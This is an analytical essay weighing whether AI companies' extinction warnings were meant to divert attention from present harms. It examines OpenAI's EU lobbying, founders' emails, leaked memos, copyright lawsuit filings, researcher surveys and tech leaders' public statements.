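| Zhanggong | Riots and other possible protests | Instructions on "emergency events" | Orders to government staff | Posts within hours of a riot |
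| Sugar | Sugar's part in heart disease | Stated aim of protecting sugar's reputation | Payment to Harvard scientists | The group's earlier findings on fat |
| Hyperloop | None, since Musk criticised the train openly | Biographer's account, which the biographer disputes | No known campaign | Debate over the rail project |

A written statement of purpose that names the subject to avoid is much stronger evidence of diversion than funding or timing. In the TikTok case, the "bonus point" email is more convincing than everything else combined. Honest campaigns also cost money, as Open Philanthropy's fellowships did, and people who sincerely fear AI will speak up when an AI system does something alarming. Statistical tests can show whether warnings cluster around bad news for a company, but not why.

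The organisers in the three better-documented cases also hid their involvement. The letters praising Facebook did not mention Targeted Victory's role, and Zhanggong's officials posed as ordinary citizens. According to Tobacco in Australia, industry research bodies usually had official-sounding names that concealed who paid for them. The heads of the AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement under their own names. That makes it look less like these campaigns, but it doesn't rule out diversion, since the signatories were the reason the statement attracted attention.

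All these cases came to light because someone leaked documents, went to court or searched an archive. A diversion that executives arranged over the phone would have left nothing to find, so the features in the table may describe careless organisers better than careful ones. The time before discovery also varied widely. The Washington Post exposed Targeted Victory's campaign about half a year after the firm promoted the "Slap a Teacher" rumours, while the tobacco companies kept most of their files private for more than four decades. The extinction statement was only three and a half years old in December 2026, so a lack of leaked instructions by then would be only modest evidence in the AI companies' favour.

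## What do the companies' private documents show?

Freedom of information requests, lawsuits and leaks have made some of the AI companies' private documents public, most of them from OpenAI. They show that OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules on its ordinary products before the extinction warnings of 2023, that its founders were privately discussing the dangers of AI by 2015, and that people at OpenAI and Microsoft expected their products to hurt publishers. Nobody in the published passages described here suggests talking about extinction to draw attention away from present harms. This is weaker evidence in the companies' favour than it sounds, because most of the documents came from lawsuits about other things.

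### OpenAI's white paper for the European Union

In June 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The Act puts stringent requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, on AI that it classes as "high risk". According to the Commission's record of the meeting, quoted in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), OpenAI worried that the law would class general-purpose systems, such as language models, as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared overregulation, though its staff never said what good regulation would look like.

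OpenAI told them in September, in a seven-page white paper. The table shows its main requests.

| Draft provision | OpenAI's objection | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A company could exempt a general-purpose system by ruling out high-risk uses, unless it had reason to expect misuse | Companies would have an incentive not to look for misuse | Exempt companies that rule out high-risk uses, check regularly for misuse and take reasonable steps against it |
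| A system would be high-risk if it generated text, audio or video that people could mistake for authentic | The text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E might both qualify | Rely on a separate duty to disclose AI-generated content |
| A substantial change to a system would require a new assessment | Safety updates would take longer | Exempt safety changes that should not harm anyone, and reverse any that do |
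| Many uses in education and employment would be high-risk | The law might cover software that helps to draft exam questions or job descriptions | Cover only uses that materially affect a person's opportunities |

Some of these objections are reasonable, since a rule that penalises a company for knowing about misuse gives it a reason not to look for it. OpenAI also agreed that a system that makes hiring decisions, or provides the main input to them, should be classed as high-risk. But the proposals would have kept its products out of that class largely because of safeguards it had designed itself. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for Perrigo, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

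OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version of the law the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on content that people could mistake for authentic. It gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained a system on copyrighted material. Leufer thought that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

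It's harder to say how much of this was OpenAI's doing, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the American government telling the EU that some duties on the makers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet. Trade associations from several countries also signed a joint paper on the subject, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the white paper at the request of European policymakers and supported the EU's goal of making AI safe.

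OpenAI does not mention extinction in the white paper. It mentions artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, only when describing its mission and the benefits it expects. The dangers it discusses are present harms, including deepfakes, disinformation, hate speech and unfair hiring, and it argues that its own safeguards or other parts of the law could deal with them.

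The paper therefore proves that OpenAI knew about several present harms by September 2022 and wanted lighter regulation of the products that might cause them. This supports one part of Kayser-Bril's account, that laws on documented problems were threatening AI companies' profits before their leaders began to warn about extinction. Such a threat gives a company a motive to divert attention from those problems.

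But the paper came about two months before ChatGPT and eight months before the extinction statement, so it can't show why anyone signed the statement. It also shows OpenAI seeking lighter rules without mentioning extinction. Mentioning it would probably have hurt OpenAI's case, because officials who had been told that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" would have wanted to know why the company thought later versions might kill everyone.

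The Commission also kept a record of a meeting on 31 March 2023, soon after the open letter asking AI labs to pause. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials it could instruct its systems to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. In the passages Perrigo quotes, OpenAI was still trying to reassure the EU, which it was unlikely to do if it wanted to frighten officials away from the subject of deepfakes.

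Leufer found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but objected when they proposed to make its own safety practices compulsory. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want strict rules for dangerous future systems and light rules for a program that drafts job descriptions. But a company trying to divert public attention would also want this combination, so the contrast between OpenAI's public and private positions doesn't show whether it was doing so.

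### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later sued, accusing Altman and his top deputy of secretly turning a charitable project into a business. In May 2026, a jury decided that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had deceived Musk, but the case made many of their private messages public.

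The earliest emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* date from 2015. On 25 May of that year, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether people could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought they almost certainly could not, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation. In November he planned to add a bylaw requiring the organisation's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

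These emails are fairly good evidence against the idea that Altman invented his concern in 2023 to hide other problems. In 2015 he had no AI product whose harms he could hide. The emails don't prove that he was sincere, because he was writing to Musk, a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money he wanted. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes Altman as leaning into Musk's fears. Even so, if Altman was exaggerating, he was probably trying to raise money.

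Altman also planned how to time a public call for regulation, eight years before the extinction statement. In June 2015 he told Musk that he would hold back a "regulation letter" until the new project was under way, then release it with a message saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. The plan would have made OpenAI look responsible, which fits the hype explanation, but he doesn't mention wanting to distract people from any other subject.

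OpenAI's founders discussed their publicity quite openly with one another as they prepared to announce the organization in late 2015. Greg Brockman, now its president, wanted messaging that would appeal to researchers they might hire. Musk wanted the public to "root for us to succeed". Musk later complained that Brockman might not understand that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people.

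OpenAI's leaders privately gave a reason for sharing their research that they left out of a draft reply to the press. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that making AI freely available could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the company got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." In March, Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at Wired that did not mention recruitment. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term because it would benefit the world, and that this might change if a technology was dangerous.

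Brockman was open about the possible change of policy, and he may have believed in both reasons. But the exchange shows that OpenAI's leaders sometimes had a self-interested reason for a principled public position and wrote it down. If they had agreed to use the risk of extinction to divert attention while they still wrote to each other so freely, one of them might well have mentioned it. By 2023 they had much more reason to be careful about what they wrote, because they ran a large company that others might sue.

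Brockman wrote in his private notes in 2017 that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed its structure three months later, "then it was a lie". The two had already decided that they wanted to form a business. A document from August 2017, which PC Gamer thinks Brockman wrote, contains the question "What will take me to $1B?" The newspapers suing OpenAI later quoted him as being "deeply motivated by the gazillions" he hoped to make, according to Truthout's *Court Filing Shows OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make "Gazillions"*.

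These notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, and that he knew OpenAI was misleading Musk about its plans or was about to. They make it easier to imagine him misleading the public too. But the notes are about OpenAI's legal structure, and his desire for a fortune isn't evidence of what he thought about extinction.

### The New Yorker's documents

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about whether people could trust Altman. It drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article as calling the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of behaviours he said Altman consistently showed,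 and the first item is "Lying". Amodei wrote in his notes that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself".

If Altman often misled his colleagues, his public statements deserve less trust, including his warnings about extinction. But the memos' accusations about his character don't show what he hoped to achieve on a particular occasion, and he could have been dishonest and still frightened. Sutskever and Amodei had both fallen out with him and later founded rival companies. Critics of the industry who accuse Amodei of the same diversion also can't easily rely on him as a witness against Altman.

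According to Semafor, some board members took the documents as proof that Altman's job entrusted him with humanity's future and that he was unfit for it. They were discussing who should run the company, not making a public statement, so at least some people in charge of OpenAI seem to have taken the large dangers of AI seriously in private. This doesn't show that Altman did too.

The article also describes a 2017 proposal that is much closer to the accusation, since it would have exploited fear of AI. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had given a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that Hedley suggested an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Brockman reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could make money by playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps in a bidding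 war. People at the company called this the "countries plan".

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to do something that leaves all of them worse off. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes him as saying the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Every government would be safer if none of them funded a race, but each would be afraid to stay out while others funded one. The threat would work best on governments that believed AI could be extremely powerful.

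OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Brockman and Hedley may remember the same meeting differently, and former employees who now work for competitors have some reason to describe OpenAI unkindly.

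If the New Yorker is right, at least one senior person at OpenAI was prepared to profit from governments' fear of AI. That would undermine the most flattering account, that the company's leaders discussed the danger only to reduce it. It would also undermine the view that they didn't believe AI could be so powerful, since Hedley recalled that nobody disputed how destructive the technology might be. But the plan was meant to get money from governments, not to distract the public from AI's harms. In 2017 few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI, and it had little present harm to hide.

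### Two memos about how to sell AI

An internal Anthropic memo is more useful because of its date. Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg texts Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the opening of the draft, "Product visions for early 2025", dated 15 June 2023, 16 days after Amodei signed the extinction statement. If Anthropic was then trying to fill the news with talk of extinction, one might expect a memo about what to tell the public to mention it.

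The memo instead called for a "concrete and inspiring vision" of how AI could transform society, both to tell the wider world about the good things AI might do and to give the product team a goal. It compared this with SpaceX, which kept its staff inspired by the idea of settling Mars while it made money from smaller rockets.

This is modest evidence that Anthropic wanted people to associate it with hope as well as danger, but product teams write about benefits whatever the communications department does. A company could also use promises to draw attention away from present harms, as Leach argued about the senators who expected AI to cure cancer, though the memo's writer gives no sign of wanting that either.

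In a sales memo that leaked in April 2026, OpenAI described Anthropic's story as "built on fear". OpenAI probably thought the story affected customers, since it otherwise had little reason to attack it in a sales document. The phrase doesn't show whether that effect helped or hurt Anthropic. Some businesses may have been choosing Anthropic because its warnings about the dangers of AI made it look careful, and OpenAI may have wanted to win them back. Or the warnings may have been putting customers off, and OpenAI may have seen an opportunity.

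In both cases OpenAI thought of warnings as marketing, which somewhat supports the hype explanation. But OpenAI's opinion of its competitor can't show what Anthropic intended, and a sales memo is unlikely to describe a rival fairly. Altman had also signed the same extinction statement as Amodei.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft knew about harm to publishers

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and its largest financial backer, Microsoft, for training AI on millions of their articles without permission. The two companies rely on fair use, an American copyright doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Their case is stronger if AI turns the articles into something new and doesn't replace the originals. On 17 September 2026, the court released parts of a filing in which the publishers quote the companies' own staff to argue the opposite.

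Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, wrote that AI products posed an "existential threat" to publishers (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). He called the products "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed under oath that chatbots had replaced some visits to the websites where information came from. When Brockman learned that employees had found a way around the New York Times' paywall, he replied "ah nice", according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*.

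Microsoft's staff were worried too. One memo quoted by Truthout described a "real risk" that AI could disrupt the employment of the people whose work had trained it. Another described a "doom loop" in which AI would damage the websites it learned from and then suffer from the loss. The memo called it highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers".

The most famous quotation comes from Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who wrote about "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In the longer version that Truthout quotes, he was predicting that millions of people would soon see what the companies had done that way, but some reports present the phrase as his own description. Weise and Isaac also report, in *Inside Microsoft and OpenAI, worry about damaging the publishing industry*, that Microsoft employees debated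 whether this was the "largest theft of labour in human history". Microsoft said that the comments were one employee's perspective and did not represent the company's views.

Even with that correction, these papers establish knowledge of the harm, the first condition of deliberate diversion, more firmly than any outside complaint could. People responsible for the products had told each other that AI might take publishers' business and writers' jobs. To connect this with the extinction statement, a critic would still need to show what the companies' leaders knew by May 2023. That shouldn't be too hard, since artists had by then been complaining loudly about unlicensed training for months.

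The documents don't establish whether the companies meant to divert attention. A company that sincerely feared extinction, one that used that fear for marketing and one that used it as a diversion could all have known that chatbots were hurting newspapers, so evidence of that knowledge does little to distinguish the three explanations. Hecht's prediction comes closest to a motive, because someone who expects millions of people to feel robbed has good reason to want them to think about something else. A memo planning a diversion would have specified what else they should think about, but the published passages from Microsoft go on to discuss the companies' dependence on the web and the quality of future models.

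OpenAI and Microsoft insisted throughout the case that these documents stay confidential, according to Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers. Companies often do this in lawsuits, but it shows that they would have preferred the public not to read about the harm. The court has not decided whether the training broke the law.

### An industry campaign about China

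The closest thing to a written plan for redirecting attention comes from an industry campaign about China. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a group called Build American AI had offered her money to promote its message. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes Lorenz's account, in which an employee of the agency running the campaign said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress as a serious risk to Americans.

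Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that has spent millions opposing candidates who want to regulate AI. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the super PAC $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, told the publication in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI, and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting but was no longer involved.

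The campaign resembles Meta's use of Targeted Victory against TikTok because in both cases paid intermediaries tried to make Americans worry about a Chinese competitor. But in the reported pitch, the people running the campaign did not name a harm they wanted the public to forget, so the pitch is evidence of agenda-setting rather than deliberate diversion. Diversion is still easy to suspect because the super PAC opposes regulation.

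Build American AI chose China as the threat to warn about and seems to have wanted the fear of extinction to look silly, which fits poorly with the accusation. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, connected the organisation to an X account called "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people who fear AI, and to "John Doomer", which posed as one of those people and used violent language. If they are right, an organisation whose allies include OpenAI's president was working to discredit a fear that OpenAI's chief executive had promoted three years earlier.

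Someone who believes the accusation could answer that the industry changed its tactics after politicians began to take extinction seriously enough to propose pauses. That may be true, and the campaign doesn't show what the industry did in 2023. But people in the industry were willing to pay for covert influence over public debate, as the campaign shows, and this makes an earlier covert campaign somewhat easier to believe.

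### What the lawsuits could have uncovered

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other, but only if they are relevant to the dispute. Musk's case depended on whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had later broken it (Fortune, 2026). Job losses, mental health and extinction were only background to the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported that protesters outside the courthouse blamed both Musk and Altman. Musk's lawyers so had no particular reason to ask how OpenAI had prepared for the Senate hearing of May 2023 or who had drafted its answers about extinction.

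The copyright case has similar limits. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for documents about the New York Times' own use of AI, but the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused because they had not shown that the material was relevant to fair use, according to SDNY Blog. The court would probably also refuse if newspapers asked for OpenAI's plans on how to discuss human extinction. Wang did order OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, but only parts of Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). So the newspapers could get private material if it was relevant to copying.

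The public sees even less than the lawyers do, because the September 2026 filings are heavily redacted and each side chose what to put in them. PPC Land notes that the two accounts hardly overlap, with OpenAI counting 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs and the publishers counting 10.8 million articles taken. Lawyers on both sides were looking for material about copying, so an email about how to answer a journalist's question on extinction could be in the same set of documents without anyone quoting it.

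This doesn't apply equally to every harm. The publishers' lawyers were trying to show that the companies knew they were doing wrong, so they would have had good reason to quote an executive who recommended talking about extinction to make people forget about copyright. The lack of such a quotation is some evidence that the documents they obtained contain no such message. A message about distracting people from biased facial recognition or underpaid data workers would have been much less useful to them. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind was a defendant in either case, so the lack of a damning email from them is even weaker evidence.

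Leaks cover subjects that lawsuits don't. Employees have given reporters accounts of OpenAI's internal arguments, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on a set of the company's Slack messages about politics. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic work on AI safety because they are afraid of what AI might do. If they had discovered their employers using that fear to hide ordinary harms, some would surely have been furious, and staff who were ready to resign over the countries plan might have gone to the press about this too. A diversion would have been hard to keep quiet for three and a half years if many employees knew about it, but much easier if only a chief executive and two communications advisers did.

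The lawsuits alone can settle little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people planning a diversion would write it down half the time, that a lawsuit about something else would uncover the document one time in five, and that lawyers would then quote it publicly half the time. If there was a plan, the public would see the document 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent, of the time and nothing the other 95 percent. If there was no plan, the public would always see nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05 in the companies' favour, so the absence of a public document is only very weak evidence that there was no plan.

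If a court had instead examined the companies' communications, the chances of finding the document and of quoting it might each be four in five. If there was a plan, the public would then see the document 32 percent of the time. Its absence would be about 1.5 times as likely if there was no plan as if there was one. That would still be only modest evidence for the companies, because the example assumes that half of those with a plan never wrote it down.

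## Do the companies' public statements and conduct fit a plan to divert?

Most of what AI executives have said and done in public does not fit a plan to divert attention very well. The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction, and Sam Altman played it down just as OpenAI's legal troubles were growing. Altman and Dario Amodei were discussing the risk before they had any harms to hide. But sincere people can still use a warning for other purposes, and critics have a better argument in a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 than in the company's warnings.

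In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responds to accusations that the companies warn of extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms, or capture their regulators. He calls all three accusations "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

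### Are outsiders as worried as company staff?

Alexander relies mainly on a survey from December 2024 by the research group AI Impacts. It went to people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, and 1,580 took part. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by the Czech technology site Smartmania, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for the 1,489 people who answered that question.

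The answers varied widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to a similar question was then 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median therefore doubled to 10 percent in about a year, while the mean hardly changed. People like round numbers, so a small change in opinion could have moved the median that far.

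Only about a tenth of the people contacted in 2024 responded, and frightened researchers may have been more willing to take part. Self-selection can distort results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their average answer was 50.5 percent. AI Impacts chose people for their publications, not for an interest in extinction, so its results are probably much less distorted than the Harvard ones.

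Smaller surveys in autumn 2026 also found researchers divided. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them in October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but that the largest group, 37.9 percent, thought the main danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought it was low or impossible to estimate.

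These surveys show that many people who don't work at OpenAI or Anthropic take extinction seriously. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because that would require a comparable survey of company staff. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading labs, but it found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

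Signatures on open letters are an even worse measure. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter, and 37 contributed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had signed despite disagreeing "with almost every line". Many worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and signed to get the attention of regulators and the public. So at least some signatories were trying to draw attention to present harms.

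Alexander also points to people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Someone only pretending to be afraid would be unlikely to give up that much, which is good reason to believe them. But both left because they disagreed with their employers, and neither decides what OpenAI or Anthropic tells the public.

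Evidence that outsiders sincerely fear extinction doesn't explain why a company repeats their message. Tobacco companies paid for honest research on air pollution, and an AI company could likewise promote an honest scientist's fear of extinction because it was useful. The outsiders' sincerity does refute the argument that extinction is too silly for anyone to believe, and that executives must therefore have a hidden reason for mentioning it.

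### What Amodei thought in 2013

Alexander writes that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. For Amodei, he cites a discussion on 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing an AI catastrophe. According to MIRI (2014), Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, had come with two others to question the staff about their strategy.

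In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei doubted much of what MIRI believed. He was sceptical that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because people could not inspect how its methods worked. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, then grows powerful and fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei thought such an AI would be very strangely designed. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might fail first, because the flaws that made them unsafe would also stop them from working.

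"The exact same warnings" is therefore too strong, because Amodei was arguing with the people who gave them. In one way, his disagreement makes the transcript better evidence of sincerity, since he had nothing to sell and cared enough about the danger to spend an afternoon or so disputing its details. By July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he was closer to his present position. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organisations building AI would cooperate instead of racing.

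Someone who had discussed a danger since 2013 could still use it to divert attention in 2023, and he would be better placed to do so than a newcomer because he would already have the arguments and the reputation. But Amodei's history suggests that he would have signed the extinction statement even if his company had had no harm to hide.

### What the heads of the largest companies have said

If talk of extinction protects technology companies from scrutiny, one would expect most of them to talk about it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested this by collecting statements from the leaders of the most valuable technology companies. Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company who had said explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. The table gives some of the others' positions.

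| Leader | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven (2023) |
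| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Accepted that humanity might one day lose control of the technology (2023) |

According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. At least one executive with a great deal to hide therefore expected talk of catastrophe to attract regulators' attention rather than divert it.

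This is good evidence against the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole promotes fear of extinction. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose interests were different. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic needed money and talented staff more than Apple did, and a frightening story might have helped them get both. Microsoft could also have stayed optimistic in public while OpenAI gave the warnings, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. But Microsoft and OpenAI would soon face the same copyright suit, and if the companies were using warnings of extinction to protect themselves, it's odd that Nadella dismissed those warnings.

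The division remained in 2026, as Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown showed. In February, Zvi's *AI #156 Part 2* still listed Huang among those who were not worried. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he thinks the biggest danger is a few companies controlling AI, and with it the information people see. A financial interest in AI doesn't push everyone in the same direction.

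Altman's position has changed more than once. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Less than six months later he said he expected "the best world ever" and did not think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction.

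Lovely attributed the change to success, reasoning that a company close to making a profit has to consider investors, lawyers and regulators, and no longer needs to warn of doomsday to attract engineers. Amodei's emphasis shifted too. In October 2024 he published a long essay about how well AI could turn out, partly because people had come to see him as a prophet of doom.

A less flattering account fits Altman equally well. He may have used fear of AI while it brought in money and staff, then dropped it when it began to threaten the business. Or he may have become less afraid. His public statements don't show which explanation is right, but neither involves diversion, and the timing doesn't fit diversion very well. OpenAI had almost nothing to hide in 2015, when Altman's language was at its most extreme. By September 2024 it faced copyright suits and many other complaints, yet he had stopped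 talking about extinction. The only disadvantage of AI he specified in his essay that month was disruption to the job market, which is a present harm.

### Hype and diversion predict different things

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that warnings about the dangers of AI help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. Serazio says that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is unproven, companies must persuade investors that they are building the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end civilisation sounds very powerful, and customers may also conclude that it can handle simple tasks such as email. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real.

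He notes that the pause letter of March 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but not that they attracted any, since ChatGPT had already given people a reason to invest.

Serazio's own research suggests a limit to the hype explanation. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If talk of danger sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would probably include some in their advertisements. Such talk may work better on investors, who are buying a share of whatever AI becomes.

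In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) is harsher about the warnings, but he thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. He still worries that alarm works as salesmanship, and he cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's view that it may provide a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not.

Salesmanship and smokescreens often look alike from outside, but they should lead a company to behave differently:

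| Question | If the aim is hype | If the aim is diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the company most want to reach? | Investors, customers and possible recruits | Lawmakers, reporters and people affected by present harms |
| How does it treat present harms? | It can discuss them, especially if they make AI look powerful | It tries to keep them out of the conversation |
| Would it still warn of extinction if AI did no present harm? | Yes | No |
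| When would it stop? | When fear puts off buyers | When fear brings stricter rules than the harms would have |

What a company says about job loss is particularly useful for telling whether it wants to generate hype or hide present harms. A company seeking hype has good reason to predict that AI will replace workers, because employers may pay for that, whereas a company trying to hide present harms would avoid the subject. Silence about biased facial recognition is less informative, because the bias makes the product look both harmful and ineffective, and either aim would lead a company to keep quiet about it.

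Some evidence counts against both explanations. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems might become, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the labs discourage current employees from speaking about extinction, mainly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company using these fears for marketing would not silence the people who feel them most.

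Mowshowitz is right that this would be a strange way to create hype, but it would be a less strange way for executives to control the message. In an essay, Amodei can present the danger together with a plan in which Anthropic continues to exist, whereas a frightened employee might tell everyone to stop. Mowshowitz shares the employees' fears. Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke publicly while working at Anthropic, so the pressure can't be absolute.

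Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos in 2026 because of what it might do. Some experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* took this as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Withholding a product loses sales, which would make it a very expensive way to divert attention from copyright. It also publicizes how powerful the product is, so the decision fits both sincere fear and hype.

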